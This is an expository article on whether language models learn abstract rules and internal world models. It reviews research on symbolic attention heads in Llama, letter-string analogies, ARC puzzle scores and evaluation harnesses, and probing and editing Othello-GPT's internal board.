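where f(c)[w] is the model's output score for the word w in the original run c, and c* is the run with the transplanted activations. If "ks" led "ixe" by 3 points before the transplant and by 1 point after it, s is 2. A head can therefore have a positive score without changing the model's answer.

The shifts appeared in the predicted layers. Transplants at the third items had an effect in early layers, and those at the final separator had an effect in middle layers. To test the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped the two words of the unfinished line, which had an effect in later layers. In each case, only a small share of the model's 5,120 attention heads passed a strict statistical test. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability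 of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same result.

They also trained a linear probe to predict the role from the heads' outputs, and tested it on problems with entirely different words. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. But the outputs also retain some information about the particular words, so they are not purely abstract. The outputs matched the pattern expected of abstract roles less closely on problems the model got wrong.

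Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads might also match loosely or abstractly, so symbolic induction heads may just be ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between how strongly each head matches literal tokens and how much it contributes to the abstract prediction, which suggests that largely different heads do the two jobs. But symbolic induction heads overlap heavily (r = 0.86) with heads that other researchers had already identified as producing "function vectors", compact codes for the task that a set of examples demonstrates.

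### Other models and other tasks

The researchers tested 13 open models from four families. With ten examples, all nine models in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families solved the problems almost perfectly, and they all contained the three types of head in the same order. The four versions of GPT-2 did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for A-B-A problems and none for A-B-B. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may emerge only in models that are large enough or trained on enough data. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest successful model, a Gemma-2 model, has about 2 billion.

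Llama-3.1 70B also went through the three stages on two harder tasks, but often with different heads. One task used word pairs, such as "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", followed by "energetic :". The other used strings of letters, where "i j k" becomes "i j l" and the model has to change "w x y" in the same way. Symbol abstraction heads' scores on the triples had a correlation of 0.20 with their scores on letter strings and 0.08 with their scores on word pairs. Even within the word-pair task, the symbolic induction heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms. The model seems to have learned many implementations of the same strategy rather than a single abstraction component that serves every task.

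### What makes the mechanism arise

Llama learned from a huge and varied collection of text, so its internals cannot show which part of the training produced these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on A-B-A and A-B-B problems and varied the conditions. Taylor Webb was also an author of the Llama study. The standard network used the design of the smallest GPT-2, and each problem had one complete triple and one unfinished one.

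They measured how far a network relied on a word-independent code for the rule. First they averaged the activations at the third item over many A-B-A problems, giving e(ABA), and over matching A-B-B problems, giving e(ABB). Then they replaced the activation z at that position in a new A-B-A problem with

z′ = z − e(ABA) + e(ABB)

and did the reverse for A-B-B problems. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gave exactly the answer that the other rule requires. This is a stricter measure than the score in the Llama study, because the answer itself has to change.

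| What they varied | Least diverse training | Most diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training problems | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of words that only ever played one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

Diverse training raised the flip rate in every comparison. The result for 200 problems is the least informative, because those networks failed altogether on new problems. Networks whose words always played the same role in training solved new problems of the familiar kind almost perfectly, but they could do so by memorizing which words were A-words and which were B-words. When Li and Webb reversed the roles in a test, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary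 passed, even when every word had played only one role in training.

Some networks changed method late in training, as in grokking. With 50 words, the standard network reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still zero, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb trained without weight decay but with dropout, another form of regularisation. A much smaller network with two layers and half a million parameters already had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate. Li and Webb think the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one found first.

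Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, features of the transformer that seem suited to symbols. Networks that used the same vector as query, key and value still reached a flip rate of 100%, as did networks with separate feed-forward weights for each position. When a small learned network replaced the usual comparison of queries with keys, the flip rate was about 90%. A plain feed-forward network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

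A network of GPT-2's design learned the task when Li and Webb trained it directly on suitable problems, so GPT-2's architecture does not explain its failure. The small transformers reproduced only part of Llama's procedure. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types, and applied the rule to the unfinished triple by gradually rotating its representation from layer to layer. Nobody knows how the network without attention applies the rule. These networks also trained on thousands of demonstrations of the rules, so they are weaker evidence than Llama that the ability arises without being taught. Al-Saeedi and Härmä, in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), likewise trained small models directly on abstract patterns, and found that two layers were enough to learn a pattern.

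### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers also disagree about whether language models apply rules reliably to unfamiliar material. This dispute centres on letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In 2023 Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave a range of these problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

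Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiarity with the alphabet. GPT-3 did worse on the problems in *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023), which used an artificial alphabet and larger steps between letters. A larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), compared 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It reordered 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and printed the new order in the problem.

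For example, suppose "b" and "u" trade places, so the alphabet starts "a u c d e" and later runs "q r s t b v". If "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", then "q r s t" should become "q r s b", since "b" now follows "t". A solver using the normal alphabet would answer "q r s u". On simple problems like this, people remained accurate with the altered alphabets, while all three models became much less accurate. On more complex problems, both people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet.

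Lewis and Mitchell found mixed results in two other kinds of problem. In grids of digits with one missing entry, the models' accuracy fell sharply when the gap was not always in the bottom right corner, but it hardly changed when symbols replaced the digits. In analogies between stories, the order of the answer options affected the models' choices but not people's. The symbol result suggests that the models did not depend on familiar digits, while the other two suggest that they depended on features of the format unrelated to the analogy.

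By then, Webb, Holyoak and Lu had replied to Hodel and West, and to earlier results from Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They agreed that GPT-4 does badly on shuffled alphabets when it answers directly, but found that it did about as well as people when it could write and run code. They argued that the models have trouble counting, which they need to do to find the next letter in an unfamiliar list, but no general trouble with analogies.

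The improvement shows that GPT-4 could identify the rule in many of the problems it had failed, because the code gives the correct answer only if it carries out the correct rule. It is weaker evidence that counting was the only difficulty. Lewis and Mitchell found that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, though the models may still have struggled to do this within a larger problem.

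The internals of Llama-3.1 70B suggest how that could happen. On letter strings in the normal alphabet, it solved 99.2% of problems that moved a letter forward and 82.0% of those that moved one back. Yang and colleagues found that its retrieval heads first fetch the letter to change, and feed-forward layers then seem to turn it into its neighbour. In a shuffled alphabet, the neighbours learned from ordinary text don't help, and the model has to read the right one off the printed list. A model could therefore have the abstract part of the procedure and still get the answer wrong. This explanation is untested, because nobody in this exchange looked inside a model as it worked on a shuffled alphabet.

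GPT-4 was the newest model that either side tested. Lewis and Mitchell left models trained specifically for reasoning, and prompts that ask for intermediate steps, to later work. Their results are good evidence that the models of 2023 were brittle when they had to answer without working through intermediate steps, but they don't show how current models would do.

### Whether a network needs built-in symbols

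Marcus and others had long argued that human-like abstraction requires built-in machinery for symbols. Llama-3.1 70B is evidence against this for simple rules, because its attention heads learned to label roles without anyone designing them to. A defender could reply that attention already provides part of the machinery, since it compares items with each other and keeps the address of a piece of information separate from its content. Li and Webb's altered networks weaken this reply, at least for the first of Llama's three stages. But their results cover only a handful of rules about repetition, and a network might need more built-in machinery for rules as varied as those in the ARC grid puzzles.

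Yang and colleagues also see their findings as support for Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that human-like thought requires some form of symbol processing, whether innate or learned. Every model that mastered the triples had developed its own form of such processing. But Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies solved new problems for a long time with a flip rate near zero, so success on this task doesn't always require a symbol-like code. It is also unclear whether Llama's code is fully symbolic, since it contains traces of particular words. People's reasoning also depends partly on what they are reasoning about, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether approximate symbols explain this dependence in either people or language models.

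## The ARC grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, contains hundreds of puzzles, each with its own rule. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. Language models usually receive them as text, with a digit for each colour, such as 0 for black and 3 for green.

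The puzzle below takes its rule from the original collection but uses smaller, invented grids.

```
Demonstration 1          Demonstration 2          Test
2 2 0 4    2 2 0 3       5 0 6 6    3 0 6 6       7 7 0 8
2 0 0 4 →  2 0 0 3       0 0 6 0 →  0 0 6 0       0 0 0 8 →  ?
0 1 0 0    0 3 0 0       5 0 0 0    3 0 0 0       7 7 0 8
```

In both demonstrations, groups of three touching cells keep their colour and smaller groups turn green, which is written as 3. In the test grid, the 8s form a group of three and the 7s form two separate pairs, so the 8s stay as they are and the 7s become 3s.

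A solver might instead conclude that the most common colour stays the same and every other colour turns green. That rule also fits both demonstrations, but it gives the wrong answer on the test grid, where it keeps the four 7s and turns the 8s green. In other puzzles, two rules can give the same answer. When they do, the score does not show which one the solver used.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

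The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging AI systems by their skill at a task, because a developer can give a system almost any skill through unlimited practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it did not already know, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

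Chollet gave the difficulty of generalising a formal definition:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test cases. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is that length for someone who already has T. If S takes 100 bits to describe from scratch and 30 bits given T, the difficulty is 30/100, or 0.3. If T already works on the test cases, the difficulty is zero. Chollet did not calculate this difficulty for the ARC puzzles, and he listed that among the test's weaknesses.

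To control for prior knowledge, he limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals. To control for practice, he gave the test puzzles rules that do not appear in the public training puzzles, and kept some of the test puzzles secret.

He wrote that ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", and explicitly included deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He thought a solver might instead search for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations. He was describing the techniques of 2019, so a later success does not contradict him. He also called his claims about what a human-level solver would imply "highly speculative", and warned that there might be unintelligent shortcuts to solving ARC.

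His later remarks were more general. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called large language models a "big interpolative memory" and said he had designed ARC to resist memorisation. On 28 October 2024, the introduction to *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) stated, "Deep learning is not enough to beat ARC Prize." The ARC Prize was a competition for solving the puzzles, by then renamed ARC-AGI-1.

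### From 30% to 88% in a year

Progress was slow at first. *The IQ Test That AI Can't Pass* (2024) reports that the best score on hidden puzzles in a 2023 contest was 30%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best program in the 2024 ARC Prize reached about 54%. The program used a language model that its developers had trained further on altered copies of puzzles, and trained again during the test.

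In December 2024, Chollet and colleagues tested a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 on another 100 hidden puzzles. It solved 76% with low reasoning effort and 88% with high. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough", less than two months after the warning that deep learning was not enough. Whether o3 refutes that warning depends on what counts as deep learning, since OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. But o3 was much closer to an ordinary language model than to the search over grid programs that Chollet had outlined in 2019.

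Human scores depend on the puzzles and the number of attempts. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% on a public set of puzzles somewhat easier than the hidden ones. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave people 75 of the public training puzzles and up to three attempts at each. Forty supervised participants solved about 90%. Online, 220 people solved about 80%, after the researchers excluded anyone who solved ten or fewer.

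ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that competition entries run under strict computing limits, so that score does not show how well the largest models could do.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, gives scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard test, according to ARC Prize's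 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and sends the model's moves back to the game. In July, after its models had done badly, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

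ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features that the model's developer designed. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to none. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

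The adapter result suggests that Astra could infer the rules of nearly all the games, and that it lost many points in the standard test because it lost track of what it had worked out. ARC Prize defends the standard harness, arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a generally intelligent system should manage with its own notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

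With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but it first published that expectation alongside the result. The action count covers only the experience a player gains within a game, while Chollet's definition also includes everything the system learned beforehand.

### What practice contributed

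Some of that earlier experience came from ARC itself. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, cite reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Chollet allows this, and the hidden puzzles follow different rules from the training ones. But it means these models had not learned to solve grid puzzles from ordinary text alone.

To test for the effects of practice, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public test puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the rules unchanged. GPT-5.2 solved 77% and 81% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in two runs with digits, but only 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the usual format. Lewis and Mitchell, however, had found that a similar swap in simpler digit grids hardly affected older GPT models. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles in the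 unfamiliar format, so familiarity with the digits explains only part of its success.

A much smaller network became skilled at a particular set of puzzles through practice rather than efficient learning. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, trained a transformer with 18 million parameters from scratch on the demonstrations of 1,600 new puzzles. It answered 17.6% of the test grids correctly with three demonstrations per puzzle, and 77.4% with 24. The higher score beat every large reasoning model they tested, but those models saw only three demonstrations per puzzle.

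Reinforcement learning probably also contributed. ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. Beger and colleagues found that o3 solved 77% of them in text form, while GPT-4o, which lacks this kind of reasoning training, solved 15%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

### Right answers from unintended rules

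ConceptARC has 480 test grids covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Beger and colleagues had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write a rule along with each answer. Team members then judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the solver must return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common digits, which stand for colours, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but it ignores position. In another puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour digit and removed the first two. The digits are arbitrary labels, and Gemini's answer was wrong.

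The table gives results for medium reasoning effort with access to Python. The human figures come from the 2023 study, in which participants saw the puzzles as images.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grid, text | 76% | 60% | 55% | not tested |
| Intended rule, text | 57% | 46% | 57% | not tested |
| Unintended or wrong rule, as a share of correct grids (text for models) | 27% | 27% | 19% | 7% |
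| Correct grid, images | 29% | 6% | 7% | 73% |
| Intended rule, images | 40% | 24% | 14% | at least 54% |

Accuracy on text therefore overstates how often o3 found the intended abstraction. Ranking models by accuracy can also be misleading. o3 got about 20 percentage points more of the grids right than Claude, but the two found the intended rule equally often. This comparison is in the second row, which combines the study's figures for correct and incorrect grids.

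The comparison with people has weaknesses. People saw colours, so they could not have used shortcuts that depend on digits. The 2023 study kept people's rules only for correct grids, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to judge. Leaving these out raises the share of people's rules that were unintended or wrong from 7% to 9%, still well below the models' shares. A written rule might also differ from the process that produced the answer, but the models' grids matched their written rules in more than 90% of cases.

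An unintended rule fits everything the solver has seen, so it isn't a mistake in logic, but it may fail on the next grid.

### Right rules behind wrong answers

With images, accuracy instead understates the models' ability to abstract. All three models wrote the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, Gemini about four times as often. They had found many of the abstractions but often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 6% to 29%, probably because it could use image-processing software.

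Text puzzles can understate ability too. Claude's accuracy without Python rose from 60% to 73% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Models also struggled when they had to reproduce a large grid. On puzzles that involved removing stray cells from a picture, o3 solved 47% and people solved 89%. On counting puzzles, where the answers are usually small, o3 solved 80% and people solved 61%.

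### Does the rule carry over?

A solver that has found the rule should be able to apply it to any number of new grids. Mondorf and colleagues gave ten test grids for each of their 1,600 puzzles. The best of the large models, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the grids correctly. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Even a solver that knew every rule but slipped on one grid in ten would get all ten right in only 35% of the puzzles. But that solver would answer 90% of the grids correctly, so occasional slips cannot account for Qwen's results.

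Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule in ways other than solving the puzzle. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Five recent models solved 63% to 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

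Part of this drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The researchers also assumed that a person who had grasped a rule would pass all five, but did not test this. Their more telling result is that when a model wrote a correct program but failed another test on the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, only 21% of the wrong answers agreed with the model's own program. Each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again and could not consult its program. The result therefore shows that models found the rule unreliably, not necessarily that they ignored a rule they had already worked out.

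Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read the demonstrations. They measured how often two puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had more similar activations than two puzzles with different operations. The figure peaked at 73% in a middle layer, compared with 50% expected by chance, and fell only to 72% when they compared puzzles that looked alike. A measure that used only visible features of the grids reached 60%. The model therefore represents something that puzzles with quite different rules have in common. The researchers did not intervene on these activations, so it is unknown whether the model uses them to produce its answers.

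## Othello-GPT and the board it was never shown

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether changing its activations changes its predictions. Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that the two main studies of it are perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models.

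Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an Othello board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc between the new disc and another of the player's own, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves that shows who first filled a square doesn't directly show who holds it now.

The three diagrams below show the centre of the board, with letters for rows and numbers for columns. B and W are black and white discs. It is Black's turn in each diagram, and an asterisk marks a legal move.

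```
     Start            After E3 and D3    With D4 edited
     2 3 4 5 6        2 3 4 5 6          2 3 4 5 6
C    . . . * .        * * * * *          * * . * *
D    . . B W *        . W W W .          * W B W *
E    . * W B .        . B B B .          . B B B .
F    . . * . .        . . . . .          . . . . .
```

Black opens with E3. This traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and the black disc on E5, so it turns black. White replies with D3 and captures the black disc on D4 in the same way. Black can now play any of the five squares from C2 to C6.

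### Legal moves without a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that players can fill. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, that there are two colours or that a board exists. The researchers generated 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random, so the network had no strategy to imitate. They trained a second network on about 140,000 championship games between people.

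On new games, the first network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the second network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that open with C5. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on the original test was still only 0.02%. Some test positions may have matched boards from the training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network received only moves, and none of its training sequences began with C5.

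### Reading the board and changing it

If the network keeps track of the board, its activations should contain the state of each square. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. For the network trained on championship games, the nonlinear probes' lowest error was 9.4%.

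Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng praised the result. Mitchell was unconvinced, because a nonlinear probe might compute the board from a compressed list of the moves.

The interventions partly answer this objection. Take the position after E3 and D3, and suppose a researcher wants the network to treat D4 as black. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations x at the latest move in small steps,

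x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss when the desired board counts as the correct answer, and α is the size of the step. They continued until the probe reported the new colour. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board, so the researchers repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards. In one game that they traced through the layers, the network restored the original colour one layer after the first edit, and the change lasted only after further edits.

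With D4 black, C4 is no longer legal, because a disc there would trap nothing. D2 and D6 become legal, since each would trap a white disc against D4. C2, C3, C5 and C6 remain legal. A successful edit should therefore make the network stop predicting C4 and start predicting D2 and D6, even though the list of moves is still E3, D3.

Li and colleagues tested 2,000 edits of a single square. For each one, they took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as the edited board had legal moves, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. For 1,000 edited boards that could occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the network's predictions without the edit against the same boards. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network cannot have memorised the legal moves for these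 unreachable boards, because they never occur in a game. The D4 edit produces one such board, since each player always has three discs after two moves, but the edited board has four black discs and two white ones.

The researchers used the same technique to find which squares matter for a particular prediction, changing one square at a time. The network trained on random games relied almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. The network trained on championship games also relied on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned which moves good players choose.

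### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the original probes had been trained on unsuitable labels. They instead labelled each square as empty, belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or belonging to the opponent ("theirs"), and linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes trained on the same network with black and white labels reached 75.0%, and guessing each square's most common state at that point in a game reached 61.8%.

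Both sets of labels describe the same board, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe computes a score am + bt + c, where a, b and c are fixed numbers, and must score black discs higher than white ones. The two possible scores for a black disc are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which average c. The two for a white disc are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also average c, so black discs cannot always score higher than white ones. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is probably how the original probes succeeded.

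Encoding pieces as "mine" and "theirs" is useful because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is then the same on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, each switching between odd and even positions every turn.

Knowing the right labels made editing much simpler. To make D4 black when it is Black's turn, they added the probe's direction for "D4 is mine" to the activations h at every layer:

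h′ = h + α w(D4, mine)

Editing the internal board left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc from the board left 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also made nearly perfect edits. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed, and she changed her mind about the evidence from probes.

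### How much of the board is guesswork?

A probe can score well without any sign that the network has computed flips. After E3 and D3, someone who remembered who had placed each disc and ignored captures would be wrong only about D4 and E4. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such guessing goes over whole games. He trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that included who had placed each disc but involved no flips. They classified 80% of squares correctly, which he calls the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. He then calculated what share of the gap a probe recovers:

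U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The linear probe for black and white had an accuracy of 74%, so U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. It did worse than the classifiers that ignored captures, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes captures. A nonlinear probe reached U = 0.45. That figure depends on how well Garg's probe was trained, since the 1.7% error in the original study would give U above 0.90 if the two sets of test positions are comparable.

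With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the floor was 81% and a linear probe reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. This probe is too simple to work out captures from a list of moves, so the network must have computed nearly all of them. The edits test whether the network uses the result, which Garg's measure does not.

### One rule or a bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves within its eight layers. A person would update the board after each move, adding the new disc and flipping whatever it traps. Othello-GPT cannot work through a whole game this way because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need one layer for each of up to 60 moves.

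In 2024 students in a training programme created by Nanda looked for the method Othello-GPT uses to track the board. As Mitchell recounts, they found many separate decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 had just been played and B4 and C4 were occupied. This is often right, because a disc played on the edge at A4 can capture the discs in line with it. But if A4 captured discs only along a diagonal, the discs in that row kept their colours, and other rules have to correct the mistake. The students conjectured that the network adds up many such heuristics and has no short, exact algorithm for the board.

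Mitchell takes this seriously as an objection to calling the result a world model. She wants a world model to be abstract and easy to use, as well as causal. Rules about particular squares would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board. The network for modular addition was just as narrow, but it had learned a compact procedure. The students found no such procedure in Othello-GPT, but they did not rule one out.

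Some earlier results also fit the objection. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes got the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that it uses simpler cues when few squares are empty. But when they edited the internal board in 1,000 late positions, the network's predicted moves still matched the edited board, with an average of 0.11 errors. It seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

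The students' rules may be local, but the network stores their results systematically, in a format shared across squares. An eight-layer network has to check many squares in parallel, so even a good solution might look like a mass of small rules. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found the shared format in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Separate linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues could build these directions by combining one set of codes for squares with another for mine, theirs and empty, using the same method throughout. Their probe reached 99% accuracy with little more than half the parameters, and its codes for squares reflected the rows and columns of the board. They could also edit several discs at once with almost no errors.

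### Seven models, changed rules and illegal moves

Other architectures learn the game too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same games, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With 2 million games the error rate was still 8–17%, and with 2,000 it was 34–77%. Versions pretrained on ordinary text usually did no better than those trained from scratch, and often did worse.

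When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3–6% even after training on all the games. A model that updated the board exactly should do almost as well on the second move as on the first, so this result favours the heuristics account. Yuan and Søgaard could also map the activations of one model closely onto those of another. They regard this as stronger evidence of a shared board than probes can give, but it is weaker than they suggest because they compared the models' final layers. All the models had learned to predict the same legal moves, so their activations there could be similar even if none of them represented the board.

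In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether the internal board depends on one particular set of rules. They trained transformers on equal mixtures of two games. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can lead to a different board than in ordinary Othello. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. A network trained on ordinary Othello and either variant did not build a separate board for each game. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe.

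They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions for the two boards at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation of one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way, so the network had learned the same structure under both sets of names.

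Where two rule sets disagreed about a square, a small circuit in the middle layers determined which game's rules the network followed. Chawla and colleagues pushed this circuit in each direction on lists of moves that were legal in both ordinary Othello and the first variant. Without the intervention, next moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%. These results are evidence against the network using a separate bag of heuristics for each game, but they do not show how it fills in the shared board. It may still use many local rules to do so.

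When two games rarely share a list of moves, the network may keep track of only one of the boards. On lists that were legal in both ordinary Othello and the game with disappearing discs, probes in the middle of the network read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the other board with only 67%. In random games of the variant, the moves almost never stay legal in both games past the tenth move, so tracking both boards would have helped the network little.

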